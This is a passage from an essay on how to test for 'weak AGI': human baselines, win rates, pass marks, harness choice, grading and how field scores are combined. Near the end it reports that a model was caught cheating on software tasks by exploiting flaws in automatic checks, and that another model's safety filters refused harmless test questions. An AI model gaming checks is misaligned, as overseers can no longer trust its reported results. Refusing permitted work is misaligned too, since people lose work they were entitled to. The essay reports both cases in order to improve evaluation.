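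Pay affects how hard people try, which can greatly change how they compare with AI. AwarenessBench paid $70 for a test of up to five hours, which may be enough for a student but is low for an engineer. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the length of task at which Claude Opus 4.5 and METR's human testers do equally well. Its author agrees that METR's testers had fairly weak incentives. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the estimate would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. The projected date for reaching human level would move only from early to late 2026.

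People may also do badly because they don't know how the test works. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), human experts and AI models designed experiments in AI research, and a separate coding agent carried them out. An automatic monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per attempt by the humans, compared with 0.5 for the best model. Three-quarters of the human rejections were for lack of detail, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time. The experts were apparently learning how to write for the monitor, which isn't normally part of a researcher's job. Rejections didn't use their computing budget, so the effect on their scores may have been small. A practice task would have made the comparison fairer.

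### Whether people may use AI

The hardest condition to set is probably which tools people may use. A reader of Todd's essay objected to any definition based on human ability because a mathematician with software can do far more than one with pencil and paper, and any choice of tools seems arbitrary. For professional work, a reasonable choice is to give people the tools and time they normally have, although those tools now often include AI.

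Studies differ on whether human participants may use AI. AwarenessBench banned chatbots and search engines, while *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let its 424 participants use AI as long as they didn't rely on it exclusively. The right rule depends on the question. Comparing a system with accountants who work without AI shows whether it can match an accountant, while comparing it with accountants who can use that same system shows whether an accountant still adds anything to its work.

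Weak AGI concerns the first question, so the professionals in its baseline should work without AI, or only with tools from a fixed year before AI did much of the work. This makes the comparison somewhat less realistic, since a programmer who has worked with AI for three years may be out of practice without it. The rule is also hard to enforce when people take the test at home.

### What testers should report

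*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Its section on human baselines works for almost any profession.

| | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | A suitable summary, such as the average score | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences from the AI's test |
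| Conditions | Time allowed and tools available | How the testers motivated people, how long they spent, and any problems |

Their model answer describes 15 imaginary experts with PhDs who have eight hours and the internet but no AI. They earn $200 an hour, with bonuses of up to $200 for high scores. The microbiologists average 71% on questions in their own speciality and 58% on others. Reporting these scores separately is useful because an average of the two would understate how well specialists do their own work.

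The checklist covers only reporting, so a tester could follow it and still recruit the wrong people. Even so, companies were not meeting it when it came out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist and found that the reports gave many of the details inconsistently and omitted a few.

### Why one expert's answer is not enough

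Many tests of professional work have only one human answer per task. On GDPval, for example, graders compare the AI system's work with one expert's. This shows which of the two is better, but not how either compares with the rest of the profession, since the expert might be outstanding or might have done worse than usual on that task.

Suppose a tester has no idea how good a system is, so every percentile from 0 to 100 seems equally likely. If the system then does better than one randomly chosen professional, there is still a one-in-four chance that it is below the median. If it does better than four out of four, the chance falls to about 3%. Several professionals therefore need to do each task, or at least each of a group of very similar tasks.

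Having several answers doesn't help much if the tester keeps only the best. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best attempt at each task as the human baseline. The best of three people chosen at random is, on average, at the 75th percentile of their group. Claude Opus 5.5 beat this baseline by reaching the same scores with less than half the computing time for experiments, so it was probably well above the median expert at this part of AI research. However, the experts' results varied a lot, and there were only a few experts for each task.

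### Reading a win rate

A win rate of 50% corresponds to the median professional if the human answers come from randomly chosen professionals. Suppose an AI system always produces work of median quality. Half of the professionals do better and half do worse, so the system wins 50% of its comparisons.

Now suppose the testers recruit stronger experts, whose work varies just as much but is on average at the profession's 70th percentile. A standard deviation measures how spread out results are, and on a bell curve the 70th percentile is 0.52 standard deviations above the median. The system wins only when an expert's work is at least 0.52 standard deviations below the experts' own average, which happens 30% of the time. The system has exactly reached the profession's median on this task, but its win rate makes it look much worse than a professional.

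GDPval's 50% line is probably a stricter standard than matching the median professional, because OpenAI recruited highly experienced professionals for it, but nobody knows by how much. A tester could find out by having ordinary professionals do some of the same tasks and comparing their work with the experts'. If the ordinary professionals won 35% of the comparisons, 35% would be the fair pass mark for AI.

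The test also needs a rule for counting ties. If a system wins 40% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 45%, its "win or tie" rate is 55%, even though it loses more often than it wins. Counting each tie as half a win gives 47.5%. With the same share of ties, a system as good as the experts would win 42.5% and lose 42.5%, so its "win or tie" rate would be 57.5%. A test that uses the "win or tie" rate, as GDPval does, should therefore set the line for equal quality above 50%.

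An average win rate can also hide complete failure in some fields. A system that wins every comparison in law and accounting but none in nursing and engineering averages 50% over the four fields, the same as a system that wins half its comparisons in each. But the first system reaches the median in only two fields, while the second reaches it in all four.

A high average doesn't guarantee success at most tasks. Suppose a system is at the 90th percentile of professionals on 40% of tasks and the 45th percentile on the rest. Its average win rate against randomly chosen professionals is 63%, but it is below the median on 60% of tasks. A tester has to compare the system with the median professional on each task, then count how many it passes.

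### Other pass marks

The median is only one possible pass mark, and for many purposes it isn't the most natural one. A customer may only want work that is good enough to use. Data from Patwardhan and colleagues show how much easier this standard can be to meet. GPT-5's work lost to the expert's on about 61% of GDPval comparisons. When they asked other experts to rate a set of these losing products, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the work even though the human's was better.

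If those ratings are typical, and if every product that beat or tied with the expert's was usable, about 82% of GPT-5's products were usable. The model would therefore score 39% if its work had to match or beat the expert's, but about 82% if its work only had to be usable. The same experiment could lead to a headline that AI can do most office work or one that it usually loses to professionals.

A standard of minimum acceptable work has one advantage over the median: it doesn't depend on how good other people are. If most surveyors' reports miss serious damp, a system could match the median surveyor and still be no use to someone buying a house. But people have to agree on what is acceptable, and a minimum tends to be low. Licensing exams set one kind of minimum, and GPT-4 passed the bar exam comfortably even though its written answers were worse than those of most people who passed.

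The 90th percentile fits the ordinary meaning of "expert" better than the median does, and it suits decisions about whether AI can do work that people now send to the best firms. But it is much harder to measure. If a tester recruits ten professionals at random, there is a 35% chance that none is in the top tenth. The tester needs 29 people to be 95% sure of getting at least one, and a sample of that size would already give a fairly good estimate of the median.

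An employer might instead ask whether the work is as good as they expect from their own staff, as Epoch AI does when it tests models on tasks from its own research. Managers understand this standard well because they apply it every week. But it varies between employers. A law firm that hires only the best graduates expects more than one that struggles to fill its posts. Managers may also expect more than their staff usually deliver. They could check this by grading a mix of staff work and the AI system's work without knowing who produced each piece. If more than half of the staff's work fell short, the standard would be above the median for that office.

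The median is a reasonable compromise for weak AGI. Estimating it takes fewer people than estimating the 90th percentile, and it usually demands more than a minimum standard does. It also represents what a client would get from a typical practitioner. Its main weakness is that it doesn't reflect how bad the bad results are.

### Rare serious errors

A translator might make a few small mistakes in every contract, while a system translates 99 contracts very well but leaves out the word "not" in the hundredth. The system would win nearly every comparison, and its median quality would be excellent. But the company that signed the hundredth contract might have been better off with the translator, because the missing "not" could reverse one of its terms.

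Patwardhan and colleagues found some errors of this kind. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing products were "catastrophic", a label for errors such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud, or an insult to a customer. If none of its other products was catastrophic, that is about one in 55 of all its products. If a firm saved $300 on each task but one task in 55 cost it $50,000, it would lose an average of about $900 per task to these errors, three times what it saved.

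The same ratings weren't published for the human work, so it isn't clear how much worse than the experts GPT-5 was. Doctors also give wrong diagnoses, so a fair rule would require the system to reach the median in quality and to make serious errors no more often than professionals do. To check the second requirement, testers have to define a serious error for each field and count the professionals' errors as well as the system's.

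Rare errors take a lot of testing to rule out. If a system completes 220 tasks, the size of GDPval's public set, without a catastrophe, its true catastrophe rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 tasks without a catastrophe. Few benchmarks of professional work are that large, and having experts grade that many products would be very expensive. Testers could get more information by concentrating on tasks where a catastrophe is likely, such as prescriptions for patients with several illnesses. They couldn't treat the error rate on those tasks as the rate for ordinary work, but they could compare it with professionals' error rate on the same tasks.

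For some work, it may be more practical to accept a system that makes serious errors, as long as someone can catch them easily. Automatic tests might reveal a bad software change in minutes, while a mistake in a will may be discovered only after the client has died. The limit on serious errors should therefore be strictest where mistakes are hard to notice or reverse.

### Limits on time and cost

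A pass mark also needs a time limit, since an answer's quality may depend on when it arrives. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats speed as a separate measure and cites a self-driving car, which must notice a hazard quickly as well as correctly. For most office work, the natural limit is the deadline a client would set. If lawyers normally return a contract in two days, it makes little difference whether a system takes four minutes or four hours.

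A cost limit meant to rule out absurdly expensive work would often let today's AI systems spend more than they do. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, while one by a human expert cost $9,123. They think the models might have done much better with the same budget as the people. When they made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, the cost rose by 53%. The model reached the same scores with about 28% less computing time for experiments, but the result was uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

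The cost of an AI system's work should include every attempt and any time people spend checking or correcting it. If a system produces 20 drafts for $2 each and a lawyer spends an hour choosing the best, the lawyer's hour is probably most of the cost. The cost of human work should include the same kinds of expense, such as software and a supervisor's review. A tester can then set a limit, such as the normal price of the work, and fail any system whose work costs more.

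## Running the tests and grading the work

After settling the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark, a tester has to decide what will take the test. It could be a bare model, which answers each request once and has no tools; a model in a harness that lets it open files, run programs, keep notes and try again; or a team of agents, in which one copy of a model does the work and another checks it. All three might have the same product name, but their scores can be very different.

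### One model in two harnesses

The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles of the earlier ARC-AGI tests. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and reach it in few moves. The organisers tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

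ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for Astra, each from a different harness. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down. It scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098. In the second harness, Astra also kept its private reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed the conversation when it grew long. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of $18,817. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points more than its best result in the standard one.

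OpenAI had explained the likely cause a few weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, it also discarded the oldest moves. The model therefore had to work the game out again each turn from a partial list of moves and some brief notes. Changing both settings raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the explanation.

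A change of harness can also make a comparison between models unfair. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the standard harness. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement.

### Which score to use

A definition of weak AGI should use scores from systems that keep their reasoning between steps, as in the test that produced the 99.9% score. These games aren't professional work, though, and neither score counts towards the definition. Removing a system's reasoning after every step is like handing an audit to a new accountant every ten minutes, with only the previous one's notes. An employer would also use the system with its memory switched on, which TNW notes any developer can do.

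ARC Prize's case for the neutral harness is reasonable. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and a shared interface makes it easier to compare models from different companies. But weak AGI requires a comparison with people, who remember their thoughts between moves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If people do about as well on the unpublished games used for Astra, then Astra beat the average tester in both harnesses, and the choice of harness might not affect the verdict.

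Not every harness should be allowed, because one written for a particular test can contain part of the solution. If a programmer adds a maze-solving routine before a test full of mazes, the score partly measures the programmer's work. Before seeing any results, the tester should choose a harness that customers can get, then use it unchanged for every task. Its tools should also be comparable to those of the people in the baseline. ARC Prize makes this point about a third set-up, in which Astra could write and run its own code, while the people who took the test had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

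ARC-AGI-3 is probably an extreme case, because a game can last for hundreds of moves and each move depends on what the player has learned so far. On DrugDiscoveryBench, a test of computational work in drug research, Scale Labs lists Astra at 68.7% in one harness and 65.4% in another. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the gap could be chance.

By the rule suggested earlier, a team of agents counts as one system if it takes every task through the same interface and nobody chooses which part to use. The tester then has to count the cost of all its members. Results from separate systems can't be combined as if one system had produced them. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it afterwards, so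 the discovery doesn't count as something Astra can do.

### Preferences and checklists

Whether a system passes depends on how its work is graded. Suppose a café owner wants a new menu. The system's version has every dish and price right, so it gets full marks on a checklist, but graders prefer a designer's version. The owner would still pay for the system's menu, so it passes a test of client acceptance. When the owner asks for two changes, the system makes them but also brings back last year's price for the soup, so it would fail a trial that included revisions.

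In a blind preference test, the method GDPval uses, graders compare the system's work with a person's without being told which is which. Nobody has to define good work in advance, which helps with things like menus. But the result depends as much on the person's work as on the system's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also point out that some tasks leave little room to improve on the human version. For example, if an accountant got a simple calculation right, even a perfect system can only tie.

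A rubric is a list of features the work must have. Mercor, a company that builds tests with professionals, uses rubrics to grade APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. One task is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. An AI model checks each answer for the facts in the rubric, and Brand and Burnham find this reasonable because the facts are fairly objective. This grading is also cheap enough to repeat often. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the leading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points.

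Rubrics work less well when quality is hard to break into parts. A logo can have the right colours, name and file format and still look amateurish. Partial marks are also ambiguous. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models completed about two-thirds of the rubric on Epoch AI's own work. A model could in principle get such a score by doing two-thirds of its tasks perfectly or by leaving a third of every task unfinished, and an employer would much prefer the first. To test for weak AGI, the tester would also have to mark professionals' work with the same rubric.

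### Would a client accept it?

The main test of client acceptance is the Remote Labor Index, which the research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. It contains 240 projects, most of which came from freelancers on Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project includes a client's brief, the accompanying files and a professional's finished work. One project is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another is to make a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, to go with a recorded voice-over.

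The professionals reported how long each project took and what it cost. Projects averaged 28.9 hours and $632.60, but a few large ones raised both averages, and the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The biggest projects took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. All 240 projects together cost $143,991.

The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work with clients or in teams, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also needed products that graders could inspect in a web browser, which ruled out jobs like back-end programming. As Brand and Burnham observe, these exclusions tilt the test towards design, video, audio and 3D models. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of ability in law or accounting.

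Three graders compare each AI product with the professional's. They have up to 20 minutes and take 11.4 on average. Each grader judges whether the AI product satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. A project passes if the majority say yes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. No client is involved, so the test measures what trained graders think a client would accept. A real client with $200 to spend might be easier to please, or might reject good work because of a preference they forgot to include in the brief.

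In the first results, Manus, an AI agent, led with only 2.5%, ahead of Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.1% each, GPT-5 with 1.7%, ChatGPT agent with 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.8%. Manus did even worse by price, completing projects worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. Nearly half of what the AIs produced was of poor quality, and over a third was incomplete. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

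The set-up probably made the agents look somewhat worse than they were. According to Brand and Burnham, the agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The testers later improved both the time limit and the software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so most of the weakness was real.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. By then the agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two, because it costs more for the same amount of text. The rise from 2.5% therefore reflects both better models and better test conditions.

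The next jump was larger. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's launch page from November 2026, listed an automation rate of 41.3% for the new model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no margin of error for these rates. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin for 41.3% would be about six percentage points either way, much smaller than Fable 5.2's lead. But Opus 5.5 leads Astra by only one project, 51 to 50.

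### Several days at work

None of these methods involves a client who changes their mind, a manager who gives feedback or a new procedure to learn. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng proposed a test that does. In his Turing-AGI Test, an AI system or a skilled professional gets a computer with an internet connection, a browser and video-calling software, and a judge designs several days of work for them. For example, the judge might train them as a call-centre operator and then have them take calls, with feedback along the way. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

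Ng's main argument is that developers can't tune their models to the work because nobody knows it in advance, and that a judge who can invent new work can look for weak spots. The original Turing test had this advantage too, but it rewarded deception. Ng recalls that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

This is the most realistic of the four methods, and the only one that directly tests learning on the job. But as a definition of weak AGI, it has no rule requiring breadth. A system that could only answer calls would pass if the judge chose a call centre. Judges could also make the test as easy or as hard as they liked, so two systems with different judges would take different tests.

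A tester could fix this by drawing the occupations at random from a list, keeping the work secret until the trial starts, and giving the same days of work to several professionals. This would be expensive, since five professionals working three days in each of 50 occupations would take 750 working days, not counting the judges' time. It would be more practical to grade a large number of tasks as finished products and run live trials in a few occupations, to see whether systems that do well on the products also do well over several days.

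Blinding is also harder, since a voice or an unnaturally quick reply can reveal which worker is the machine. When that happens, the trial should rely more on results that a judge's feelings can't affect, such as how many callers had to call back.

### How far to trust the graders

Graders who reject nearly everything will usually agree by chance, so high agreement between them is weak evidence that their grades are sound, though testers often cite it. The Remote Labor Index had 94.4% agreement when it came out. Two graders who each approved one product in 40 at random would agree about 95% of the time.

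Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. Suppose two graders agree on 90% of products. If each approves half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8, which is high. If each approves only 5%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is slightly below zero. Mazeika and colleagues expect raw agreement to fall as AI products become more complex. Lower raw agreement at today's pass rates could still be better evidence of careful grading than the original 94.4%.

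When few products pass, wrong approvals distort the score more than wrong rejections do. If a system actually succeeds at 2% of projects and graders wrongly approve 3% of its failures, its score more than doubles, to about 5%. Mazeika and colleagues therefore audited every AI product that the graders had marked as a success.

Automatic graders would make all this much cheaper, but their errors can change from one generation of models to the next. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both products in real software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. They adjusted its strictness until it matched the human graders on four older models, which had a combined rate of 3.3%. Then they tried it on newer ones:

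| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would be useful for comparing two systems, but not for deciding whether either has reached a pass mark. GPT-5.5's work on an architecture project suggests why. The project asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader who looked only at the picture would have approved it. Testers who use an automatic judge should have people regrade a sample of each new system's work, since a correction based on last year's models may not hold.

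Polished presentation can also mislead human graders. Brand and Burnham found little information about how GDPval and the Remote Labor Index encourage graders to think like a paying customer instead of judging by superficial features. The risk is greatest when a system's content and presentation improve at different rates. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra's analysis was better than its predecessor's on simulated projects lasting several weeks, but its presentation was worse. A grader who judged by appearance could have concluded that the newer model was worse overall.

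Length can mislead graders in the same way, because a 30-page report looks thorough even if 20 pages are padding. A tester can measure this by giving some graders a long version of a report and others a short version with the same facts and conclusions. If the long version gets better marks, the graders are rewarding length. Separate marks for accuracy, usefulness and presentation also help, as long as the tester decides beforehand how much each one counts.

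### Success once and success every time

AI systems often give different results when they repeat a task, so a score also depends on the number of attempts. The web-programming project Ruby on Rails (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in 63 runs, presumably three per task. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 runs (92%) and solved 20 tasks (95%) at least once. If each task was run three times, it solved either 18 or 19 tasks (86% or 90%) on all three runs.

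Those numbers are close together because Fable 5.1 rarely failed. For a less reliable system they spread apart quickly. If every attempt has the same chance of success and doesn't depend on the others, four attempts give these results:

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 95% | Over 99.99% | 81% |

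Some published scores resemble those in the middle column. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, mentions that Astra scored 99.2% on a test of taking software apart to see how it works, "within four attempts". Under the table's assumptions, a model that succeeded on 70% of individual attempts could get that score. Astra may well be more reliable than that, but this score alone doesn't show it.

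The same issue affects time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete with a given probability. A hypothetical system might succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and lose ten percentage points each time the length doubles. It would then succeed on 70% of half-hour tasks, 60% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. A headline could correctly give its time horizon as two hours, at 50% reliability, or as 15 minutes, at 80%.

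Time horizons also depend on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. That works for programming, but the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones in the Remote Labor Index. Models still could not do some jobs that take people little time, such as writing down a piece of music by ear, but they finished in minutes some illustrations that would take a person hours.

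As with rare serious errors, failures matter less where an automatic check can catch them, because the system can try again. For weak AGI, the tester should run each task several times and compare the system's typical attempt with professionals' typical work. Professionals sometimes do poor work too, so requiring the system to succeed every time would set a higher standard than they meet. If the system checks its own drafts and chooses the best without help, that counts as one attempt, provided its cost includes all the drafts.

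### Signs that a result is wrong

If a model scores much lower on new tasks, the old ones may have leaked into its training data. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but 7.8% on the unpublished ones. The public games may just be easier, so this gap doesn't prove a leak. The Remote Labor Index reduces the risk of leaks by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private. Scale Labs also lists a model only if its developer is seeing the prompts for the first time.

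Answers can also leak through the web. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks are set at a point in time that has since passed. One is an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that can search the web may now find out what happened, which the professionals who did the task couldn't do. A tester can block pages published after the original work, but copies may survive elsewhere.

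Help from the tester is harder to spot, because it may happen before the recorded run. Telling a system which file formats the graders can open is harmless, since a client would do the same, but pointing it to the spreadsheet that contains the error does part of the task for it. The tester should publish every instruction the system received and say whether anyone rewrote the instructions after a failure.

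Testers can also repeat a whole test until they get a result they like. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call this "benchmaxxing". After releasing Astra, OpenAI changed five of the scores on its launch page. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it made things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. An executive at Snorkel AI said that such figures often change in the last hours before a launch, so the changes may be innocent. But readers can't judge a final score without knowing how many times the tester ran the test and why they chose that result.

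Systems sometimes pass an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it, which raises the score although the work remains undone. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Someone should therefore read a sample of the attempts that passed, including the steps the system took.

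Missing results can push a score either way. Fable 5's first published score on the Remote Labor Index was 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Giving both figures was right because it let readers see that the missing projects made little difference.

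Refusals are a similar problem. Fable 5's safety filters sometimes blocked harmless test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers could then count a failure or pass the question to an older model, Opus 4.8. In one collection of tests, about 8% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. Suppose a model completes 70% of all tasks and refuses another 8%. Without the filters, it might have completed anything from 70% to 78%. A client gets nothing from a refusal, so a test of the product on sale should count it as a failure. If refused questions go to the older model automatically, the result is fair for the two models together, and the tester should report it under both names.

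## Combining results from many fields into one verdict

Suppose a tester has finished with ten fields and knows where a system's typical work ranks among that of the professionals in each one. These results are invented:

| Field | System's percentile among professionals |
|---|---|
| Programming | 95 |
| Translation | 92 |
| Market research | 90 |
| Accounting | 85 |
| Contract law | 80 |
| Insurance claims | 75 |
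| Technical writing | 65 |
| Engineering design | 55 |
| Customer support | 40 |
| Office administration | 20 |

The system beats the median professional in eight fields and falls short in two. Whether it is weak AGI depends on the breadth rule, which turns the ten results into one verdict.

### Four breadth rules

The simplest rule is to count the fields in which the system reaches the pass mark. Here it does so in 80% of them, which meets a definition that uses the word "most", such as the one in Levels of AGI, but not one that requires 90%. The general formula applies the same rule to tasks instead of fields.

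A tester could instead average the ten percentiles, which gives 69.7. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten numbers multiplied together, is about 64. It equals the average when all the numbers are the same, and falls further below it the more uneven they are. The minimum is the worst result, 20.

A second system, at the 52nd percentile in every field, shows how much the rules differ.

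| Breadth rule | Uneven system | Steady system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fields at or above the median | 80% | 100% |
| Average | 69.7 | 52 |
| Geometric mean | 64.0 | 52 |
| Minimum | 20 | 52 |

The uneven system scores higher on both means, but the steady one passes a larger share of fields and has a higher minimum. For weak AGI, the share is the right rule, because excellent programming doesn't make bad office administration better. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves more generally that, however the abilities are weighted, one system can have a higher average than another and still do worse on whichever ability is critical. The paper concludes that a combined score can be used to rank systems that already qualify, but shouldn't be used to decide which ones qualify.

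Averaging percentiles also treats every ten-point gain as equal. If skill follows a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile requires skill to improve by a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from the 89th to the 99th requires 1.1 standard deviations, more than four times as much. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that putting two scores on the same scale doesn't show that equal gains in them represent equal improvements.

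Counting passes treats the 20th percentile and the 49th as the same failure, but a tester can show the difference by reporting the share of fields passed at several pass marks. The uneven system reaches the 80th percentile in half of the fields, the 55th in 80%, the 40th in 90%, and the 20th in all of them. Majumdar defines a measure of this kind, the highest score that a system reaches on a chosen share of tasks.

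The choice of rule usually affects how systems rank much less than whether a given system qualifies. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well models handle long documents, ranked 26 models by the average, the geometric mean, the minimum and the harmonic mean, and the rankings were nearly identical. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it penalises low scores even more than the geometric mean. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper gives 50.6, apparently by mistake). With a pass mark of 60, the model would pass on the average but fail on the harmonic mean.

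The rule also affects what developers work on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates the fewest tests a developer must train a model for to put it at the top of an averaged ranking. Because only the total counts, the developer starts with the tests where training adds the most points. If the uneven system had to pass 90% of its fields, its developer would probably work on customer support, which is only ten points below the median, and ignore office administration. Under the minimum rule, the developer would have to work on office administration first.

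Each field contains many tasks, so a tester who counts fields applies two rules, one for passing a field and one for passing the whole test. Suppose a system passes a field by reaching the median on most of its tasks, and must pass most fields to qualify. It could qualify by succeeding at 51% of the tasks in 51% of the fields and failing everything else. If the fields have equal numbers of tasks, that is only 26% of all tasks. Counting tasks directly, as the general formula does, avoids this problem.

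### Which fields count for more

So far, every field has had the same weight. Suppose the two fields the system failed, customer support and office administration, employ 45% of the workers in the ten fields but account for 15% of the wages. Suppose also that a panel of experts gives those two fields 30% of the total importance.

| Weights | What they assume | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Every field on the list matters the same | 80% |
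| Employment | Every worker's work matters the same | 55% |
| Wages | Pay measures the value of the work | 85% |
| Importance | The panel's judgment is sound | 70% |

Under all four weightings, the system passes a requirement of more than half but fails a requirement of 90%. It would pass a 75% requirement with equal or wage weights and fail it with the other two.

Employment weights suit a government that wants to know how many people do work that AI can match. They count part-time and full-time workers equally, which a tester can correct by using hours instead. Wage weights suit an investor, or anyone who wants to know what share of total wages AI could affect. But pay also depends on bargaining power and how many people are allowed to do the job, so it is a rough guide to how much the work matters. The gap between 55% and 85% is probably larger than a real one would be, because it requires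 workers in the eight fields that AI passed to earn about 4.6 times as much, on average, as those in the other two.

Importance weights can include things that pay doesn't reflect, such as how badly people would suffer if nobody did the work, but it is hard to find a fair panel to set them. O*NET's importance ratings don't solve this, because they compare tasks within one occupation, so a surgeon's most important task and a barber's could both get the top rating.

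If every field has equal weight, the result depends on how the work is divided into fields. Suppose a system passes eight fields out of 10, including programming but not office administration. If office administration is split into scheduling and record-keeping, and the system fails both, it passes eight fields out of 11, or 73%. If programming is instead split into web and database programming, and the system passes both, it passes nine out of 11, or 82%. The system can do the same work in either case, but under a 75% requirement it would fail with the first list and pass with the second. Employment and wage weights don't have this problem, because the two new fields divide the old one's workers and pay between them. On a list like the one Kan and colleagues use, equal weights would also count chip design as much as law, which employs far more people.

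Real test results also depend on how the fields are weighted. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI models design their own tests, then measured how closely the results matched those of 14 established benchmarks: six for coding, five for office-style work and three for reasoning. When each benchmark counted equally, Astra's test scored 22.8 and Grok 4.7's scored 22.6. If each field counted equally instead, Astra's lead would grow from 0.2 points to nearly five, because its test was weakest on coding, the field with the most benchmarks.

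For weak AGI, hours of work are probably the best weight. If people spend a million hours a year on one task and a hundred on another, the first is a much larger part of human cognitive work. Wages are a good second weighting to report.

### Fourati's criticism of averages

Hendrycks and colleagues average the scores for the ten abilities in their definition of AGI. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that averaging lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. He says that human abilities depend on each other and that a complex machine can do only what its weakest part allows. On this view, a system that can't remember anything new isn't general, even if it knows a lot of mathematics.

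He replaces the average with a family of means that has one adjustable exponent, r:

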